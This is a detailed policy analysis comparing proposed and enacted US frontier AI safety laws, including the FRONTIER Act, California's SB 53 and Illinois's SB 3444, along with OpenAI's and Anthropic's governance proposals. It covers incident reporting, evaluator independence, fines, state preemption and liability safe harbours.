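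Deadlines for reporting incidents don't solve this. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, and SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers it. If criminals download a model in March and use it in an attack in April, and nobody knows which model they used until the police identify it in November, the developer can report the attack seven months after it happened and still meet both deadlines. Members of the public can submit reports under both texts, but a victim may not know which model was involved. A business that runs downloaded models for thousands of customers might notice an incident much sooner, but neither text requires it to report unless it is also a frontier developer reporting on its own model.

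Emergency orders have a similar limit. An order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, related companies, and people who knowingly act together with them. The developer would have to stop distributing the model, but an unconnected person who had already downloaded it could probably keep using it.

A proposal can also be too hard on open models. If a law required developers to monitor every use or withdraw a model on demand, a company that kept its weights private could comply, but an open-weight developer could not. Anthropic lists restrictions on access to already-deployed models as a possible remedy in extreme cases, and it could obey such an order by changing settings on its own service. The remedy may still be justified, since somebody ought to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. But for open-weight developers, a general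 duty to be able to withdraw a model would amount to a ban, and legislators should debate it as one. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all lack the shutdown duty that SB 1047 had proposed. Without that duty, protection against a dangerous open model depends mostly on tests before release.

### Harms short of a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

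If 10,000 swindlers each used a model to steal $200,000, the total would be $2 billion. The definition would not cover these thefts, because they were separate incidents and people directed them. It also would not cover a medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 60 patients in 60 towns. Discrimination in hiring, leaks of private conversations and job losses are even further from the definition.

SB 53 uses almost the same definition, but it oddly leaves out a model's help to a human hacker building a cyber weapon. It does count a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight. The FRONTIER Act counts both. Anthropic would concentrate on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Its list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which both laws include.

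The EU's rules are much broader. CSIS reports that under them a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment can each be a serious incident. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers are also asked to consider large-scale manipulation.

The FRONTIER Act came from a wider draft, the Great American AI Act, which also addressed jobs. The wider draft's sponsors promised better data on AI's effect on the labour market and more transparency when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act contains neither measure. Even the wider draft did not satisfy the Consumer Federation of America. Its director of AI and data privacy, Ben Winters, said in the *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* that the draft failed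 to protect people's data, pocketbooks and livelihoods.

The best defence of a narrow law is that officials can administer it. They can count deaths and ask a laboratory to test whether a model helps someone make a virus. Discrimination is harder to test for in a laboratory, because one customer may use a model to write poems while another uses the same model to screen job applicants. The AI Now Institute criticises compute thresholds because risk depends closely on where people use a system. That dependence is also a reason to deal with hiring discrimination in a law about hiring.

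The sponsors can reply that other laws remain available. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says states could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that loose drafting could still affect state laws that protect patients and consumers.

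But critics are right that the harms narrow bills omit are often the ones that would cost a product business most. A company with 500 million users might never cause a catastrophe, but it will probably face complaints about fraud, privacy or bad advice every day. If rules on those harms cost it $2 per user each year, it would pay $1 billion a year, or 100 times the $10 million compliance cost in the earlier example. The $2 is invented, but the cost of protecting users tends to grow with the number of users, while the cost of testing a few models for biological weapons risks does not.

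Anthropic has long championed the focus on catastrophe, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of Obernolte by the watchdog Revolving Door Project. The profile also says that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized that focus, but the group's statement on the bill does not include that criticism. Anthropic says it chose these risks because they are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and that it expects the list to change.

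That is a decent reason to start with those risks, but it doesn't justify treating them as the whole of AI safety, as the bills' vocabulary encourages readers to do. The bills define a "critical safety incident" in a way that does not include a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. A company can support such a bill and say it supports AI safety regulation without taking on any new duty concerning most of the complaints its customers make.

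Legislators may also be responsible for the narrow scope. CSIS found that the more modest state bills had become law while the most burdensome had failed, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had reason to keep only what they thought could pass. A narrow law does little damage if legislators go on to deal with the other harms. The omission is more serious if the law blocks states from addressing those harms, or if Congress passes one AI safety act and decides no more are needed.

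### Models already on the market

Exempting products already on sale, as the tobacco law did, is called grandfathering. American power plants show what can happen when the exempted products last for decades.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal emission standards for new power plants, while existing plants mostly had to meet only state limits. Adding pollution controls to old plants was expensive, and legislators expected those plants to close eventually. But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep them running, since any replacement would have to meet the stricter standard. Under amendments passed in 1977, owners needed a permit and modern controls if they modified an old plant in a way that significantly increased its pollution. Routine maintenance did not count as a modification, so owners and the government spent years in court arguing over which repairs were routine.

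In 2010, generating units that had started up by 1978 produced 45 percent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity, but emitted 75 percent of the sulphur dioxide and 64 percent of the nitrogen oxides from fossil-fuel plants, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012). For the same amount of electricity, they emitted more than three and a half times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units. This was partly because many newer units burned natural gas, which contains very little sulphur. Congress had capped sulphur dioxide from old and new plants together in 1990, and the old ones still emitted most of it 20 years later.

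In AI, a threshold can exempt existing products as effectively as a cutoff date. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order was just above the compute used to train the largest model then in use, so it excluded every system in operation, as the AI Now Institute pointed out.

The current texts exempt existing models from some duties but not others. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require transparency reports only for new or substantially modified models, so a model already on the market may never need one. But a large developer's safety framework must cover its older frontier models too, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have no cut-off date. The risk reports Anthropic proposes would cover every model a developer still offers to outsiders, whatever its age. The EU's exemption for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 ends on August 2,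 2027.

As with power plants, much depends on what counts as a modification. Under SB 53, a large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set the criteria, which is better. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is "deployed", so a developer might argue that further training doesn't count as one if the model is sold under the same product name.

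For now, this is a smaller problem than it was with power plants. Developers quickly replace their models, usually with more capable ones, although open-weight copies of old models can stay in use indefinitely. Skipping a transparency report also saves a company far less than skipping pollution controls. The incentive would be much stronger if models had to pass a review before entering the US market, as they eventually might under Hassabis's proposal. A developer could then avoid the review by presenting each new model as an update to one already on sale. Such a law should set an end date for any exemption for existing models and let the regulator decide what counts as an update.

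## Testing whether the duties can stop anything

A law can cover every model a company builds and still leave the company free to release whatever it likes. If the only duty is to publish test results, the company can publish alarming ones and start selling the model the same day. So once readers know what a proposal covers, they also need to know whether it could ever make the proposer do something it doesn't want to do.

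OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, is a blueprint for a federal law that includes a mandatory government test. The blueprint gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Khan (2026) asked what each provision would need in order to work, in a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

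The table applies seven questions to the blueprint, Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act. Legislators wrote the FRONTIER Act, but the same questions apply to its duties.

| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the company have to change anything? | Yes, mainly audits and more disclosure | Yes, mainly published outside reviews | Yes, mainly assessments by a licensed verifier |
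| Can anyone block a release? | No | Possibly, depending on the option chosen | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| What if the regulator is late? | The developer may release the model | The model stays on sale | Assessments start later, or never |
| Who writes the measurements? | CAISI, with developers' help | The developer, with an evaluator's second opinion | The verifier, with official approval |
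| Who chooses and pays the evaluator? | The government for CAISI's tests, the developer for audits | The developer, unless the government steps in | The developer |
| Who checks redactions? | Nobody in particular | The evaluator | The Under Secretary |
| What does a violation cost? | No figure | An unstated share of revenue | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

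### Turning existing practice into law

The baseline for the first question is what the company did in the year before it made the proposal. By that standard, the two companies already do much of what they ask for. OpenAI points out that frontier developers already work with CAISI on pre-release tests. Anthropic already submits its systems to CAISI and to Britain's AI Security Institute. Both companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required large developers to do so.

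Some duties would be new. OpenAI would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and hire an auditor every year. Organisations certified by CAISI would also examine OpenAI's internal use of models and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic would have to let its outside evaluator publicly disagree with its view of the risks.

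AI companies want a law that mostly repeats their existing practice, which seems to require little new of them. After California passed SB 53, Anthropic called for a federal law "enshrining these practices". CSIS found that the state bills that passed were the ones that mirrored industry practice. Such a law can still be useful, because companies can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and no outside standard stopped them.

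The law would also bind companies that lag behind. If a leading developer already spends $50 million a year on safety testing and a rival of similar size spends $5 million, a law requiring the leader's level of testing would cost the leader nothing extra and the rival another $45 million a year. But the rival was saving money partly by exposing other people to danger, so the public has a reason to want the gap closed. The objection that the law raises rivals' costs is stronger if the law prescribes the leader's own method, as Dickinson feared.

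The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but lets it rewrite the framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised not to release a model above a certain danger level could therefore raise the level, release the model and publish its justification afterwards. Only the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could prevent this, and nobody has written those yet.

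Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a firmer rule in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A regulator would set minimum standards and could revise their technical details, but could never lower the margin of safety. That would make the standards much harder to weaken, though it could also lock in an early standard that turned out to be stricter than the danger justified.

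### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. Khan says this is where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory", because the evaluator cannot block a release.

The developer would still face some pressure, because it would have to tell the public what CAISI had found, which might frighten off customers, and it could be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe. A company also cannot pay out more than it has. If an engineered virus did $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $2 trillion could not pay for most of it, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest accidents.

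OpenAI would withhold the power because it believes good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Developers could share models with independent researchers and other testers before or during CAISI's review. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a single government censor out of the decision. The worry became more concrete in June 2026. According to Settra (2026), in *06.30.2026 The Framework Podcast*, by the end of the month the Commerce Department had partly restored Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, while the company's consumer model, Fable 5, stayed suspended. An office with that much power could favour one company over another or make a bad decision that nobody else could correct.

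But this argument supports having several testers, and it does not rule out giving someone the power to act on what they find. For example, five organisations could test a model and a judge could decide whether to stop it. The government also stopped models in June without any such law, so leaving the power out of a statute does not guarantee that officials won't use it.

Anthropic's position is stronger, but it would still allow a law that imposes fines and includes no power to block a release. Amodei wrote that the government should have legal authority to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models. Anthropic's framework lists ways of doing this only as "possible approaches", separately from the enforcement measures it recommends in every case, and suggests that legislators could begin with a lighter version.

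In the fullest version, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further covered models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
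- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency's power. One option could require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, except for temporary measures against imminent dangers. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists concluded that a model could help someone make a virus, but the developer and its evaluator both disagreed, the agency could not act against the model unless it found fault with the evaluator's independence, qualifications or access. This would protect a developer from a hostile official, but the outcome would then depend on which evaluator was chosen.

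OpenAI's plan is stricter than Anthropic's on timing. It would require that CAISI get a chance to test a model before release. Under Anthropic's plan, an outside evaluator would review the developer's latest six-monthly risk report, so a new model could be on sale for months before the review appeared.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, licensed evaluators, called independent verification organisations, would test models but could not block them. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or its development.

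This is a real power to stop things. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims, though the developer could ask the department for a hearing. ARI wants tougher regulation than the bill offers, but it would let an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. In return, the bill would protect developers by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

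The bill is much weaker when the danger is serious but not imminent. If a verifier finds a developer's safeguards inadequate and recommends five changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it intends to do. It could reply that it will make one of them next year. The Under Secretary would receive the verifier's written opinion that this is not enough and could order another assessment, but refusing a recommended change is not on the bill's list of offences that carry a fine. The bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap, but closing it in the bill itself would be safer.

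### When the regulator is late

OpenAI also proposes a statutory deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency was most overloaded.

For example, suppose CAISI can test two models at a time, each test takes 60 days, and the deadline is 90 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two on day 60, two more on day 120 and the last on day 180, so three of the five could go on sale on day 90 without a completed evaluation. Developers racing one another are quite likely to submit models at about the same time. The blueprint also has no provision for pausing the countdown if a developer is slow to hand over what CAISI needs.

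Money would help up to a point. Khan infers funding of roughly $100 million a year from the draft Great American AI Act, but expects the main shortage to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay far more. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. OpenAI's blueprint would delay the mandatory evaluations until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and sets no date for that.

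Under the opposite default, a model could not go on sale until CAISI had finished. An underfunded or hostile agency could then block it by doing nothing, and companies with models already on the market would benefit, as makers of older tobacco products did when the FDA was slow. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. In the example, an extra 60 days would let CAISI finish four of the five evaluations. The clock should probably start only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need.

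The FRONTIER Act has a less obvious delay, because very large developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first licence took another three months, developers would have until about the end of September 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until March 2029. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. The Secretary's emergency power does not depend on a verifier being licensed, so it would be available in the meantime.

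### Who writes the measurements

A law may require action when a model becomes dangerous, but somebody has to decide how to measure danger. For example, a regulator might test models on 100 laboratory tasks and impose extra duties on any model that can do at least half of them. A model that can do 55 would be subject to those duties. If developers then persuaded the regulator to add 20 harder tasks that the model cannot do, its score would fall from 55 to 46 percent and the duties would no longer apply, even though the model would be as dangerous as before and the law would not have changed.

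For this reason, Khan thinks that influence over the measurements would last longer than influence over the statute. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would write the methods, but it would work with the developers and rely partly on figures they supplied. Some of this is almost unavoidable because the developers have most of the expertise. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. But there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the main dangers in the blueprint.

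The FRONTIER Act would let each verifier propose its own measurements when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports this because detailed technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. That is a good argument in such a fast-changing field. The difficulty is that verifiers would have to measure whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's test for whether a developer has reduced the risk enough.

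That comparison can depend on a probability that nobody knows. A verifier might estimate that a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $10 billion if each life is valued at $10 million, so the model passes. If a second verifier puts the chance at one in 300, the expected loss is about $33 billion and the model fails. Both estimates might be defensible, and a developer that can choose its verifier will prefer the first verifier.

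### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would hire the auditor for its own yearly audit. Even an honest auditor would know that a harsh report could lose it a client. The problem is worse when there are few clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so an auditor whose only clients were two of them, each paying the same amount, would lose half its income if one left.

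Developers could also choose a lenient evaluator. If three evaluators would pass a borderline model with probabilities of 50, 70 and 90 percent, a developer that knows their reputations will hire the third and face a 10 percent risk of failing. If an agency picked the evaluator at random, the risk would be 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and making their staff wait before taking jobs with developers. Most of these are options, however, and its only firm requirement is that the evaluator have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest.

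The FRONTIER Act bars large developers from tying their yearly auditor's pay to the audit's results. For the licensed verifiers of the very large developers, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It does not itself require that verifiers be rotated, assigned at random or paid from a common fund. Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market for verifiers. But competition helps the public only if verifiers compete on rigour, and their customers are the companies they examine.

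The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. They would lose their licence if a model they had verified had inadequate protection and they had not reported the problem. But the bill would protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some legal protection, few companies might become verifiers. ARI would allow limited legal protection while the government was examining the same developers, and reduce it once the public depended mainly on the private verifiers.

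ARI's own design routes all fees through a regulator-run fund, rotates the evaluators and caps the share of income each can earn from any one developer. The cap is hard to set because an evaluator that worked equally for all five developers would get 20 percent of its income from each. A 10 percent cap would exclude that evaluator unless it had other business.

With so few developers, the government could examine them itself. Both Khan and ARI think this may be the better way to start, and Anthropic says a government evaluator could eventually replace the private ones. This would remove the conflict over fees but not every conflict, because CAISI would have to recruit from the companies it examined, and some of its staff might hope to return. OpenAI proposes temporary tours of duty in government but no rules on conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods.

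### What the public may not see

Developers have decent reasons to redact safety reports, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a virus could help someone make one. OpenAI would allow redactions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan thinks those categories are broad enough to cover almost anything, and notes that the yearly audit would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, not whether its redactions were justified.

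Anthropic's answer is better because the evaluator would see the full risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also proposes a useful standard, that a reader of the public version should judge the level of risk much as someone with all the information would.

The FRONTIER Act would require a reason for each redaction and give the Under Secretary access to the full text. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction in a verifier's report went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. But the bill allows developers to hide their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and the public would mostly want to know whether those mechanisms work. The published reports will therefore be useful only if the Under Secretary reviews redactions fairly strictly.

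### What a violation costs

SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so its figure in the table is for a violation that lasts 30 days.

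| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion | Time to earn it in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, a later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duty | $30 million | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $300 million | 1.5% | 5.5 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

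Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a required report let it release a model 30 days early, and the model earned $5 million a day in profit, the company would gain $150 million. It would still be $149 million ahead after paying California's fine and $120 million ahead after paying the FRONTIER Act's. The EU's maximum fine would exceed the gain, and even a 30 percent chance of paying it would make the violation unprofitable on average. Companies also care about their reputation, so a small fine may hurt them more than the money alone would, but a legislature shouldn't count on that.

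A fixed fine, like a fixed compliance cost, is hardest on the smallest company. Anthropic avoids this by proposing fines that scale with revenue and increase for repeated violations. But it gives no percentage, so even a fine of 0.005 percent of revenue would fit its proposal. A revenue-based fine also needs a minimum. Company B spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, but three percent of its $30 million revenue would be only $900,000. The EU's €15 million minimum deals with that case.

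OpenAI's blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" without giving a penalty amount. It also rejects blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but does not say who could sue or what level of care a developer would owe. Khan regards this as the least developed part of the plan, and the part that would make the other duties effective.

The FRONTIER Act's largest fine, $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, might not be enough by itself to make a company comply. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, and if half of that came from the suspended model, keeping it running would bring in about $27 million a day, more than the fine. But a court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully defied the emergency order could go to prison for up to 10 years, which an executive is likely to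 take more seriously than the fine.

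## Finding the exemptions from other laws

The same bill can give a company new duties and free it from old ones. In the FRONTIER Act, the clause that limits state law begins on page 70 of 74, long after the duties its sponsors advertise. To work out whether a company would end up with more obligations or fewer, a reader should look for relief from state AI laws, from lawsuits, and from the competition laws that stop rivals making agreements.

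### Relief from state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard, or floor, and let states go further, as it did in the Clean Air Act, an example the Center for American Progress (2025) recommends. Or it can set a ceiling, which forbids states from going further. A moratorium suspends states' power to regulate only temporarily, and it need not replace state laws with a federal standard.

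The 2025 attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's tax bill. Jain (2025) reports in *Trump Tax Bill's Attempt At Banning AI Regulation Across 50 States Faces* that 260 lawmakers opposed it in a letter to Congress. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress to act.

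The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and offered federal duties in exchange. Its sponsors' list of affected laws included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law on disclosing training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

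Courts would probably have made the list longer. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let California do. A state rule on chatbots for children might fail for the same reason if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

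The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The U.S. House text does not define "new". The word might limit the ban to later laws and leave SB 53 in force, but the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, which suggests that existing laws would be blocked too.

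The clause also protects companies that have no duties under the bill, because it covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whatever the model's size. This may not matter for disclosures and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. But the part on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any kind. If a state required the makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous misdiagnoses, they could argue that the FRONTIER Act cancelled the requirement, even though the Act would impose no duties on them. This seems to be the sort of drafting problem that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had in mind when it warned about risks to laws that protect patients.

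### The gap between the old rules and the new

Preemption under the FRONTIER Act would start immediately, while most of the federal duties would start later. Suppose again that the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and that courts read it as cancelling the existing state laws. Developers would have to publish federal transparency reports on new models from that day. The federal channel for reporting incidents might not open until the end of June 2027. Large developers would not need a published safety framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028.

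So for up to a year, there might be no US law requiring the largest developers to have a safety framework, although California had required one since January 2026. The developers would probably keep the frameworks they had already published, but one that wanted to drop an awkward commitment could do so during that year.

Khan raised the same problem about OpenAI's blueprint, which specifies preemption in much more detail than the measurements and institutions the federal system would need. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same objection to the FRONTIER Act, noting that the market for private verifiers will take years to set up. It would be easy to draft a bill that ends each state duty on the day the matching federal duty becomes enforceable. A company that wants one rule instead of several would lose nothing, since it would never have to obey both at once.

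### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". States pass matching laws, and Congress turns them into a national law that then replaces them. Lehane (2026) set out the plan for the company in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would keep subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education, but should not "be asked to manage significant national security risks".

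Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants states to keep to a few core elements and warns them against "policy creep". This advice could restrain states even if Congress never acts, because a state that followed it would copy California, New York and Illinois and add nothing of its own. However, in its blueprint, OpenAI describes those laws as a foundation for federal law and says Congress should build beyond them.

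Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework. OpenAI sets a looser condition, that a "comprehensive federal framework" be in place first. A weak law might count as comprehensive if it covered every topic.

Anthropic's condition could be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as its strongest measure. If that is an agency with power to forbid releases, OpenAI's blueprint doesn't meet the condition, and the FRONTIER Act meets it only in part, because the Act's emergency power is limited to imminent catastrophes. If the optional parts of Anthropic's framework don't count, a much lighter law would meet the condition. Anthropic could settle this by listing the measures it would insist on.

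### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption say that a model built in one state is used in all of them. The bill's sponsors argued in an op-ed, quoted by DLA Piper, that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines". The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. If 20 states each required a different report that cost $500,000 a year to prepare, the reports would add $10 million a year, as much as the entire compliance cost in the earlier example.

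That patchwork hardly exists yet for frontier safety. OpenAI's own argument for reverse federalism depends on the three states' laws already being much alike. States could also accept each other's paperwork. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have treated a developer as compliant if it obeyed another state's substantially similar law, which would have removed most of the duplication without taking any power away from the states.

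Bullock's better argument for a federal law is that states lack the capacity to run a technical regulator. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors are free to compete for clients by being lenient. xAI meets California's SB 53 with a bare framework, and the state cannot make it publish more. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could regulate both audits and disclosure better. That is a reason to create the agency, but Congress can do so without forbidding states to go further.

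The main argument for state law is that states act. Bullock calls the federal half of the June draft the best framework yet proposed, but thinks the draft would do more harm than good because it would block stronger laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as the dangers become harder to deny. Congress might then leave a 2026 law in place for many years. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling".

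Preemption can still be a reasonable concession in exchange for a strong law. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's version of the trade could be "the Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good. Bullock would also accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents that replaced state rules on only those subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the June draft did. But it no longer has the draft's three-year limit on preemption, so its narrower clause may eventually block more state rules than the draft's would have.

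### Relief from lawsuits

A person injured by a careless company can usually sue for damages. A safe harbour protects the company from such claims if it has met stated conditions. A cap allows the claims but limits how much the company pays.

The best-known American liability cap protects the nuclear power industry. In the 1950s no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor might cause, and manufacturers told Congress they would not go ahead without protection. A 1957 government study estimated that such an accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. That year, the Price-Anderson Act limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government the rest. Victims of the worst accident would have recovered at most 8 percent of their property losses.

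Congress later moved most of the cost onto the industry. The operator of each site now carries $500 million of insurance. If damages exceed that, every operator pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The country has about 95 reactors, so the fund comes to roughly $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Victims accept a limit on the amount and in return get a faster and more certain payment.

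A cap on liability still weakens the reason to be careful. Suppose an AI developer could spend $100 million to remove a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Removing that risk is worth $1 billion to the public, and a developer liable for the full $1 trillion would spend the money. If its liability were capped at $16 billion, spending the $100 million would save it only $16 million on average, so on money alone it would take the risk.

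Caps also help rich companies most. The $16 billion cap does nothing for a startup worth $5 billion, which could never pay that much anyway, but it protects almost all the value of a company worth $2 trillion.

### The Illinois bill

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill with a safe harbour, was an initiative of OpenAI, according to Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of damage. A frontier developer would not be liable for such a disaster, even if it had been negligent, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

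The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) gives developers the most protection when the harm is greatest. A developer whose carelessness seriously injured 99 people, each owed $5 million, would face claims of $495 million, but if it injured 100, it could owe nothing. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify for this protection by accepting the EU's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models, and OpenAI was already doing both. Unlike the nuclear law, the bill created no fund, so victims would have given up their claims and received nothing in return.

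Bullock called the Illinois bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to a Transformer report reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbour. OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards national standards, and some took its silence about that clause as an endorsement.

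That explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 did not require anyone to publish anything. Publishing was only a condition for the safe harbour from liability, so without the safe harbour there would have been almost no bill left to support. Still, OpenAI did change its position and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill with mandatory audits that Anthropic also backed. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows the first bill going back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

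Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. OpenAI's federal blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan points out that it leaves open whether a company that follows the new rules would be immune or would only have some evidence that it was careful.

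The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to licensed verifiers but no safe harbour to developers. Its preemption clause might still block some lawsuits against developers by accident. The clause applies to any state "requirement", and in a 1992 tobacco case the Supreme Court decided that this word can include the duties that courts enforce in damages suits. A developer sued for failing to warn the public about its model could argue that the suit imposes a disclosure duty of the kind the Act forbids. A paper published by the Senate Commerce Committee similarly argued that a much broader preemption provision would block wrongful death cases.

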